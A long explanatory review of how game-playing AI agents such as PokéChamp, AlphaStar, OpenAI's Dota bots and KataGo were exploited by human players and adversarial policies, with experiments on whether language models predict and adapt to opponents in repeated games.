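In the first week of September 2024, PokéChamp played on the ladder in a format where people build their own teams. Each player had 150 seconds for the whole game, plus up to 15 more per turn. The agent ran out of time in about a third of its games and lost them. It won 76 percent of the rest, or about 51 percent of all its games.

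Its rating passed 1300 after 50 games. Karten and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 1300 to 1500 without the losses on time, which would place it in the top 10 to 30 percent of players. If those 50 games were the full sample, the 76 percent comes from only about 33 completed games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 87 percent.

There are two reasons to think the 76 percent is too favourable. Long games use more of the clock, so the losses on time probably included a disproportionate number of slow, defensive battles, which Karten and colleagues identify as a weakness of the agent. Each loss on time also lowered the agent's rating, so the site would have matched it with weaker opponents in the games it did finish.

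A faster version tested in March 2025 let the model choose each turn between a short search and the attack recommended by the damage calculation. Its rating kept moving between 1150 and 1310. Karten and colleagues attribute the drop in rating to changes in how people play, which the model's older training data would not reflect. The reduced search could also explain the drop, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

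PokéChamp won 76 percent of its games against PokéLLMon when both used GPT-4o. It still won 64 percent when it used a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and PokéLLMon kept GPT-4o. PokéChamp's search therefore seems to matter more than the size of the model, although some of these pairings may have had as few as 25 games.

### The Focus Blast case

Opponents used switches against PokéChamp despite its forecasting and search. In one recorded battle, the agent kept choosing Focus Blast, a powerful fighting-type attack, while its opponent alternated between two Pokémon that resist that type.

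Kyurem was weak to the attack it invited, but both Pokémon here resisted Focus Blast, so it isn't clear why PokéChamp chose it. The attack may have been strong enough to beat the alternatives even at half damage, or PokéChamp may have been aiming at a third Pokémon that never came in. PokéLLMon also faced its trick only once, on turn 3, whereas PokéChamp had already seen both Pokémon and the pattern of switches. Its prompt included the recent turns, so a missing record of the battle is unlikely to explain its choice.

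An opponent who switches every turn should be easy to punish, because each switch uses up an action. When PokéLLMon kept switching, its opponent used three free turns to quadruple its attack. PokéChamp could have strengthened its own Pokémon in the same way or, if it had one, used an attack that neither of the opponent's two alternating Pokémon resisted.

The worst-case rule may have discouraged the first option, strengthening a Pokémon, which works well if the opponent switches and badly if the opponent attacks. If the list includes an attack, the agent scores this option by how it fares against that attack, even when the opponent has switched on every recent turn. This would make the agent slow to exploit an opponent who keeps wasting turns. Karten and colleagues don't publish the scores from this battle, so nobody can check whether that happened here.

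They offer three reasons for the failure:

- **Incomplete opponent modelling.** The forecasts may understate how often this opponent switches.
- **Myopic decision-making.** The search may be too short to show the long-term benefit of predicting and punishing switches.
- **Overcommitment to predicted optimal moves.** Once the agent has found a strong attack, it may keep using it after switches have made it a poor choice.

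The first two reasons are possible causes, and an experiment could separate them. A researcher could add the correct switch to the list of replies and see whether the agent still picked Focus Blast, then remove the switch and let the search run for more turns. Karten and colleagues report neither test. The third reason mostly restates what the agent did. It would explain the choice if the agent picked Focus Blast more often after using it than in an otherwise identical position where it had not used it.

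A second recorded battle shows how several weaknesses can combine. PokéChamp had Darkrai in play against Blissey, a defensive Pokémon that is weak to Focus Blast. The agent switched to Enamorus, which fainted at once from hazards the opponent had laid. It then brought Darkrai back and used Focus Blast, but the attack missed and the agent switched away again. Staying in and repeating the attack would probably have been better. A simple rule to repeat attacks less often would have helped in the first battle, where the agent was too persistent, but would have done harm here.

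### Opponents who knew what they were playing

In live demonstrations, people who knew they were facing PokéChamp worked out that it handled frequent switching badly and built a strategy around this. This is the closest that evidence from recorded play comes to showing that people deliberately exploit a language-model agent's habits, since the player who used Kyurem may not have planned the trick.

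However, Karten and colleagues give only a two-sentence account. They do not report how many people took part, how many games the players needed to find the weakness, or how often the players won afterwards. Some players may have seen the agent play before or known how it worked.

Karten and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep an agent's identity secret to measure its performance accurately. That is reasonable for measuring how well it does against strangers, which is all the 76 percent from the ladder shows. Measuring how it would do against people who can study it requires a test in which opponents know what they are playing and have time to practise. Karten and colleagues also acknowledge that opponents can exploit the agent because its way of modelling them is static.

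### Counting the tricks

None of these cases shows how often people try such tricks. PokéLLMon's ladder battles lasted about 1,960 turns, and Hu and colleagues describe one trick. If the agent's opponents switched on 15 percent of turns, an invented figure close to the agent's own rate, there were about 290 turns on which the agent's attack could have hit a Pokémon it was not meant for. Some of those switches would have been planned as tricks, and others retreats that happened to work.

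The success rate is just as hard to estimate, because failed tricks are difficult to recognise. If the agent chooses a different attack and hurts the incoming Pokémon, the human seems to have made an ordinary bad switch. A successful trick, in which the agent wastes its best attack on an immune Pokémon, is easier to notice, and a researcher may well pick it as an example. Examples chosen by looking for an agent's mistakes will therefore include mostly successful tricks.

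The problem also doesn't show up in some common measures of good play. In *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2025) had several newer models play simplified battles with three Pokémon a side, and measured how often the models chose attacks that suited the types on the field. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 78 percent of its decisions. The dragon move against Kyurem would count as correct by a measure like this.

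People also attack Pokémon that are about to leave the field, and nobody has reported whether they do it less often than these agents. Karten and colleagues collected more than three million human games that could be used for the comparison. A researcher could find every turn on which a player switched to a Pokémon that resists the obvious attack, then count how often the opponent used that attack anyway. They could then do the same count for an agent facing opponents of similar strength. To distinguish a 30 percent rate from a 20 percent rate reliably, they would need about 300 such turns from the agent and 300 from people.

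## How learned agents were misled in StarCraft, Dota and Go

Most of the evidence about language-model agents comes from single battles, which can't show whether the same trick would work again. The records are fuller for older agents that played StarCraft, Dota and Go. These agents learned by playing enormous numbers of games, largely against copies of themselves, and several beat professional players. People and programs then found weaknesses that they could exploit repeatedly.

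### MaNa's raids on AlphaStar's base

In the video game StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base. Both players act continuously, and each must send scouts to learn what the other is doing. On 19 December 2018, a program called AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind, the company that built the program, describes its training in *AlphaStar* (2019). The program first learned to imitate human games, then joined a league, a growing collection of agents that play one another. Old agents stay in the league as opponents so that new ones don't forget how to beat them.

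MaNa played again in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, and this time he beat a prototype that had trained for seven days. The prototype had to move a camera around the map as people do, while the earlier agents could observe all visible parts of the map at once.

DeepMind reports the result but not how MaNa achieved it. According to The Escapist, a games magazine, AlphaStar's army was heading for MaNa's base when he flew a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. The whole army turned round and marched home, although AlphaStar could have ignored the units, which could have done some damage, and continued its attack. A viewer in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) wrote that the problem was exactly that the program had answered MaNa's transport "perfectly consistently".

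Such a raid is worth repeating because each one delays AlphaStar's attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the army needs 60 seconds to reach MaNa's base and has walked for 40 when the transport arrives at AlphaStar's base. The walk home takes another 40 seconds, so the army ends up where it started and MaNa has gained 80 seconds to build. If the transport escapes before the army gets back, he can send it in again, and the army will never reach his base as long as AlphaStar keeps responding in the same way.

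The raid worked even though AlphaStar could see the units in its base. MaNa only needed to know how AlphaStar would respond. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* said that AlphaStar chased the transport with three oracles, which can't shoot at flying units, when it could have built one phoenix to destroy the transport. If that is right, AlphaStar also misjudged what the situation required, and choosing at random among its usual replies would not have helped much.

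DeepMind had tried to make AlphaStar hard to exploit. For the December matches, it drew agents from an equilibrium mixture of the league and did not use the same agent twice, so a human opponent could not prepare for a particular one. But the agent did not change during a game, so a person who noticed a habit early could exploit it for the rest of that game.

Accounts of MaNa's win differ. The news report that opens the same forum thread credits careful scouting and a powerful army of units called Immortals. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* says that he exploited "a blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly". Both could be true, since the delays would have given him time to build his army. DeepMind published a recording of the game, so a researcher could time each raid and check whether AlphaStar's army turned back every time.

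In October 2019, DeepMind announced that a later version had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. Smithsonian Magazine reported that it could beat 99.8 percent of online players. These results don't show whether raids on the base would still have worked.

### Baiting OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot

In 2017, OpenAI built a bot for the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Each player controls a hero, and the game controls groups of weak soldiers, called creeps, that walk towards the enemy's towers. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned mainly by playing against itself. During training, it could use only a few dozen approved combinations of items.

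On 7 August, the bot won two of its three games against a professional known as Pajkatt, who won the other after buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight, then used the wand and other items to recover his health. OpenAI says the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but had never played against an early wand. Pajkatt's purchase was not on the approved list, so the bot's training opponents could not make it.

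OpenAI added the purchase to the list. Two days later, the latest version of the bot began to lose a lot of health in the first clash of each game. The developers considered going back to an older version, but found that the bot was doing this to bait its training opponents into attacking. With further self-play, it also learned to counter the bait. Self-play can therefore teach an agent both to use a lure and to counter it, but only if the training games allow the actions that the lure requires.

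The bot went on to beat two more leading players, 10–0 and 6–0, and the second called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at The International, a Dota tournament, where people played more than 1,000 games against it and tried to win by any means. Three methods worked, two of which exposed weaknesses in the bot's opening play without misleading it. Players could buy items that made their hero faster than the bot's and allowed an early kill, or they could land several difficult attacks in quick succession at the start.

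The third method, creep pulling, came closer to a lure. The player approached the bot's creeps just as they appeared and got them to give chase. After the player did this several times, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell through attrition. The player lured the creeps, which follow a fixed rule, and the bot failed to deal with the consequences. OpenAI's explanation for such failures is that the bot could become confused in situations very different from those it had seen.

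One opponent tried and failed to distract the bot with a courier, the unit that carries items to a hero. OpenAI does not say how many of the 1,000 games people won, so the success rate of each of these methods is unknown.

### The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, played the full five-against-five game. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. Before the event, OpenAI wrote that it had known the one-on-one bot would be exploitable but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Players knew they were facing OpenAI Five, could try again, and discussed its weaknesses on Reddit and Discord.

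Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after choosing their heroes. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

One team won ten games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The other 28 teams therefore shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. A single win could be luck or an unusually good game. The ten wins came in a row, and even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win its next ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. This team had almost certainly found a method that worked most of the time.

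ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the players beat OpenAI Five. They attacked along separate paths and avoided large fights. They killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base, which kept a protection on the players' buildings active. They also used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, the building whose destruction ends the game, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

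Berner and colleagues say that the agent relied heavily on large group battles, so the team was avoiding the kind of fight that suited it best. The agent had memory, because its network carried information forward through each game. But it did not control everything its heroes did, since hand-written rules decided the order in which they bought items and how the courier moved. Greg Brockman of OpenAI called these scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not change, although he thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility.

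Brockman also said that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that beats hand-written bots. The ten wins are consistent with this, since the method needed five people to coordinate for a whole game. Their approach was more like the attrition that beat PokéLLMon than a trick switch, because the players won through a long-term plan rather than by drawing out one wrong reply. The account doesn't show which parts of the plan were necessary.

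### Training an opponent to find the weakness

A program can search for weaknesses more systematically than people can. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) searched this way for weaknesses in agents that control simulated robots in simple physical games, such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. Other researchers had trained these agents through self-play. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained a new opponent, the adversary, against a frozen copy of each agent, as Angliss and colleagues later did in Pokémon.

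Freezing the agent under attack, which they call the victim, turns a game for two into a problem for one. Suppose the victim chooses action b in state s with probability π(b | s), and T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the two players' actions lead to state s′. From the adversary's side, the probability that its own action a leads to s′ is:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim's habits were a fixed part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary could learn to exploit them by trial and error. It had black-box access, meaning it could play the victim any number of times and observe its actions, but could not inspect its network. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training.

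In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary, playing the blocker, never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the games with a runner that could not see where its opponent was.

| Blocker | Blocker's wins when the runner sees it | Blocker's wins when the runner can't see it |
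|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against a normal blocker but far better against the adversary. An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average by having more information, so the runner must have been reacting badly to what it saw. The adversary won almost entirely by showing the runner a particular posture.

The adversary found this posture by searching among unfamiliar behaviours for one that made the runner fall. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all were also unlike anything in the runner's training, and each won less than 1 percent of games. The same approach worked less reliably in sumo, where lying down loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over while trying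 to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent, less than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 percent, but the runner largely forgot how to play normal opponents. Training it against both kinds of opponent reduced the forgetting. But new adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the first one. They used a different method, lying flat so that the runner tripped over them.

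### A Go program that misreads the board

The robots were not especially good at their games, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board and each other's moves before replying, so a trick that depends on simultaneous choice, like the switch to Tapu Bulu, is impossible.

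KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. A search program uses the network to explore continuations. Wang and colleagues had gray-box access, so they could run the network on any position but not see its weights. They built an adversary with a similar design and trained it on games against KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions.

The main change from ordinary self-play was in how the adversary predicted its opponent's moves when looking ahead. In self-play, a program uses its own network to predict them. This adversary used KataGo's network instead, which gave it a very good opponent model. The model was still imperfect, because the version used most ignored KataGo's search and predicted the moves the network would choose without it. It was good enough for the adversary to win even when KataGo did search.

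Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed in positions where it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once KataGo had a simple rule to stop it from passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

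Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected version, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. It encouraged KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded and captured the whole group. The adversary was a poor Go player by any normal standard and lost to human amateurs. It also beat KataGo without the correction for passing, as these results show:

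| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million positions a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Shallow lookahead is therefore at most part of the explanation. KataGo evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network, so a deeper search can still rely on a wrong estimate until it extends far enough to include the capture.

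The program misread the board so badly that, for most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. It often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. A few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions, and later training against the attack changed the same parts in a similar way. This suggests that the ring itself was causing the error.

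Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the adversary's method by studying records of its games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players later used the method against several other strong Go programs.

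This is the clearest evidence that a person can use the same lure repeatedly against an agent that is far stronger on average. However, Pelrine used a method that a machine had found. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and in one test it lost all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. After that, it won 47 percent of its games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring.

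Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' approach of training on examples of the attack, which by then made up a few tenths of a percent of the training games. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing the error.

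| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
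| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The table can't rank the defences because the amount of search differs between the rows. In the fifth row, the attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat, but the last attacker in the series still won 42 percent of games against a much deeper search.

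In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo was led into a position where it unnecessarily let the adversary capture two stones, apparently to take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal, and KataGo's position collapsed. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with the rule and its input marked the moves that the rule forbade.

Over the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo generally beat all the earlier attackers as long as it used some search, so the contest did not go in a circle as level-k guesses do. But attackers kept finding new forms of the ring that varied in size and in the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that a person would find these differences minor and could defend against every form equally well. KataGo seems to have learned how to answer particular rings without learning the general principle.

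The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the original type of network was the cause of the weakness, although a much larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent gets little practice at dealing with its blind spots when its opponent shares them, but they did not test this directly. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is learning to beat it. KataGo's policy stayed fixed throughout these attacks, so it did not learn from its losses.

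### Results from 2026

Wang and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might produce agents with fewer weaknesses. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly supports this. It compared an agent from single-player training with agents from several two-player methods, including a league and PSRO, a relative of the double-oracle method that Angliss and colleagues used for Pokémon. The single-player agent was easier to exploit than almost all the others. But a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every agent, so none of the methods had come close to an equilibrium.

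Self-play alone still produces very strong agents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, that trained without human examples or a population of opponents. It held first place on the public one-on-one ladder during a two-month trial and beat the strongest human players. The trial gave people much longer to look for weaknesses than they had with OpenAI Five. Even so, a top rating doesn't rule out weaknesses, which KataGo had despite years of public use.

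Researchers have also found weaknesses that no player could exploit through ordinary moves. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removes some of an agent's usual actions in poker and other small games. Agents trained through self-play did much worse when the attacker chose which actions to remove than when they were removed at random, and more training did not fix the problem. These agents made poor decisions because they had lost options, so we can learn little about lures from this result.

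The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for later versions.

### What the opponents exploited

An opponent can exploit an agent's predictable reply, a position the agent misjudges, or a situation the agent never encountered in training.

| Case | Main weakness | Resemblance to the trick switch |
|---|---|---|
| MaNa's raids on AlphaStar | Predictable reply | Close: a cheap threat drew a costly response that MaNa could foresee |
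| Pajkatt's early wand | Situation absent from training | Partial: he invited an attack, but the bot misjudged the fight itself |
| Creep pulling | Situation absent from training | Slight: the player lured the creeps, and the bot failed to respond |
| Ten wins over OpenAI Five | Probably play that was rare in training, along with scripted behaviour | Slight: the team followed a plan for the whole game |
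| The blocker that lay down | Misjudged position | None: the runner fell because of what it saw |
| KataGo's early pass | Misjudged position | Slight: the adversary drew out a losing action, but hid nothing |
| KataGo's ring and gift attacks | Misjudged position | Slight: the adversary led KataGo into trouble without a bluff |

The categories overlap, since an agent may misjudge a position because its training included nothing like it. They are still useful for choosing a remedy. With the information that Kyurem was about to leave the field, PokéLLMon could have picked a different move, and the trick would have failed. KataGo was not missing any such information, because every stone in the ring was already on the board. Choosing at random among its highly rated moves would not have helped either, if those ratings were wrong.

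Adding the missing situation to training can work, as it did with OpenAI's approved list of items, but it is less reliable when an opponent can vary the situation slightly and win again, as the attackers did against KataGo.

These cases show that a high average win rate is a poor guide to how an agent will do against someone who has found a weakness. OpenAI Five won 99 percent of its completed games but lost ten in a row to one team. Language models may fail for different reasons. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and KataGo developed their habits over huge numbers of games against a limited set of opponents. GPT-4 had no special training for the battles that PokéLLMon played, so weaknesses left by self-play can't explain why it attacked Kyurem with a dragon move.

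Researchers could look for such weaknesses in a language-model agent by freezing it and training an opponent against it, as Gleave and colleagues did, but the expense would be a serious obstacle. PokéLLMon generates three answers every turn, so the 20 million steps used against the robots would require 60 million answers. A small model running on the researchers' own computers would cost less.

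## Experiments on whether language models predict and adapt to an opponent

Training an opponent against a language model takes a lot of compute, but researchers can also write one by hand. In a game with two or three actions, they can program an opponent to follow a known rule and count how many rounds the model takes to adapt. They can also ask the model what it expects the opponent to do, then compare its answer with the move it makes.

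### A partner who takes turns

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used this approach with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each game lasted ten rounds. Before each round, the researchers' software gave the model the rules, the results of all earlier rounds and a request to choose one of two options. A longer version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, added Claude 2, Llama 2 and 195 human players.

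The clearest failure came in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but have different favourites. If they chose the same option, the player who favoured it got 10 points and the other got 7. If they chose differently, neither got anything. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns getting their favourite, so the researchers programmed the model's partner to alternate between the two options, starting with the model's favourite.

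GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds. It matched its partner in only five and earned 50 points, when alternating would have earned 85. Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the currency and the story around the game, and GPT-4 still didn't alternate. When they changed the payoffs, it repeated whichever option it now preferred.

They then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next choice. GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it read the same game as an outside observer. It therefore had a record of the game and could work out the pattern from it, but did not use the pattern when making its own choices. This failure looks like a fixed reply. The same may have been true of PokéLLMon, which also ran on GPT-4.

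Akata and colleagues changed this behaviour by asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's choice before making its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began to alternate halfway through the game, in round 6 according to the preprint and round 5 according to the journal version. These could both describe the same game, because the partner's fifth choice was GPT-4's preferred option anyway. GPT-4 now matched its partner in eight rounds, which works out at 71 points.

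The evidence for this remedy is limited. The published results appear to come from a single ten-round game for each pairing, and the prompt did not help in both roles. As the second player, GPT-4 matched an alternating first player in three of ten rounds with the prompt and five without it.

In a larger test with people, participants who played Battle of the Sexes against the prompted GPT-4 averaged about 0.74 points more per round than those who played against the ordinary version, and the two sides chose the same option more often. However, these participants had a reason to want the agent to predict them correctly, whereas someone planning a trick switch wants it to predict wrongly.

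Making the same choice every round can be the best strategy. In another of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects (betrays the other) gets 10 points instead of 8 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other defects too. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which was the best reply to this opponent. An experiment on adaptation therefore needs a game in which the best action depends on the opponent.

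Later models may coordinate better. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which had several of them play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. Because these models played one another rather than a programmed partner, either side could have caused a failure to coordinate.

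Zhang and colleagues extended the idea of predicting first. Their method, K-Level Reasoning, has models form beliefs about other players' beliefs, according to Yashwanth and C (2025) in *A Multi-Agent Pokemon Tournament for Evaluating Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*.

### Higher scores without better forecasts

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction-first prompting against an opponent that adapts. In its inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and, at the same time, an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to work if the employer inspects and shirk otherwise.

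The model played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's later ones. It was therefore more like a player setting a trap than a partner who takes turns, although it did not build up to one particular trick. Each version of each model played about 50 games, except GPT-5, which played more. The same game was also played by 67 people.

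| Employee | Average points, ordinary prompt | Average points, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not recorded |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not recorded |

All three models scored much higher when they predicted the opponent's move before choosing their own, including the two whose predictions were no better than guesses. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in about 99 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 95 percent, which an employer that adapts can easily punish by inspecting more often. Basing their choices on predictions made the models vary what they did, so they were harder to anticipate even when the predictions were useless.

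Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. That explanation fits GPT-4.1, whose forecasts were better than chance, but for DeepSeek and Gemini the simpler explanation is that the prompt stopped them from repeating the same reply. Across the eight groups of players, those who changed their choice more often tended to score higher (correlation 0.735). A researcher could separate the two effects by replacing the model's forecasts with coin tosses and measuring how much of the improvement remained.

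Gemini's forecasts were wrong more often than a coin toss would have been. This suggests that the employer often anticipated the forecasts and benefited from them, much as the human anticipated PokéLLMon's moves.

In the prediction-first version, Sohail and colleagues used the forecast to select the action that suited it, so the two always agreed. The experiment therefore could not show whether these models would have ignored a correct prediction, as GPT-4 did with the alternating partner. The researchers did not ask GPT-5 for forecasts, because it already reasons before answering. Without any special prompt, GPT-5 scored close to people.

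### Rock-paper-scissors against programs that follow or find patterns

In rock-paper-scissors, a player at equilibrium picks each move a third of the time and can neither be exploited nor exploit anyone. A player who wins much more than a third of the time must have found a pattern in the opponent's choices.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people using 15 programmed opponents. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who attacked KataGo.) Each game lasted 300 rounds. Four models played 20 games against every opponent, and the human results came from an earlier experiment with 411 people.

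Seven of the opponents followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the other player's last move. Someone who discovered the rule could win about nine rounds in ten. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's own choices. If a player usually chose paper after rock, for instance, such a program could expect paper and play scissors. A player who noticed this could win by playing rock.

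| Opponent | People and GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler fixed rules | Well above chance | Well above chance, and higher than people |
| Second and third most complex fixed rules | Near chance | Above chance |
| Most complex fixed rule | Near chance | Near chance |
| Two hardest pattern-finding programs | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

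GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models also found the winning reply sooner than people, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. In earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in ten-round games, and GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modelling but was worse than people. Results from the period when PokéLLMon appeared are therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do.

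The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to a trick switch, because the opponents in that row profit from the player's habits. People and GPT OSS 120B had habits that the programs could exploit. The stronger models avoided being exploited but gained little. A model could get this result by choosing almost at random, without predicting the program's choices.

GPT OSS 120B won less often as a game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of a long history. If so, a longer record can make a model's choices worse, and experimenters can't assume that a complete log gives a model the memory it needs.

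Rather than ask the models to state the opponent's pattern, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves short programs, to find programs that predicted each player's choices. The simplest good program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models kept a table of how often each move followed another, and the one for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table. Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses about how the players chose, since a program can predict a player's choices without working in the same way. They disclose that they did the work at Google, which makes two of the four models.

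Sohail and colleagues also ran a rock-paper-scissors experiment with three opponents that reasoned at different depths. The simplest did not try to anticipate the player, the next one did, and the deepest also took into account that the player might anticipate it. Each game lasted 40 rounds, and the player gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat.

| Player | Change in average points per round for each extra level of opponent |
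|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.233 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | −0.116 |
| People | −0.032 |
| GPT-5 | +0.057 |

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. Prompting DeepSeek to predict before choosing halved its decline but didn't significantly change its overall score, whereas the same prompt had helped a lot in the inspection game. The comparison with people is not quite even, because they played all three opponents in turn, with three seconds for each choice, while each run of a model faced only one opponent.

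The two studies reach different conclusions about how the best models succeed. Sohail and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 adjusted how many steps it reasoned ahead, usually to one more than its opponent. None of the programs that Wang and colleagues found to describe their models' play, including GPT 5.1's, reasons about what the opponent expects. Both conclusions come from fitting descriptions to the models' choices, and more than one description can fit the same choices. For example, an opponent that reasons two steps ahead also leaves patterns in its play, so a model could beat it by counting those patterns without considering the opponent's beliefs.

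GPT-5's higher score is much better supported than the explanation for it. Sohail and colleagues left out 45 percent of rounds in part of their analysis of reasoning depths because their method could not assign a clear depth to them. Players who more often reasoned at the apparently correct depth also did not score significantly higher.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is also a weak test of whether an agent can randomise properly, because the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move equally often. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a version with unequal payoffs that avoids this problem. Beating scissors with rock earns 4 points, the other wins earn 3, and a tie earns 2. At equilibrium, a player chooses paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, which averages 2 points. A player who chose all three equally often would average only 1.67 against an opponent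 who always played rock.

### Longer records and lessons from earlier battles

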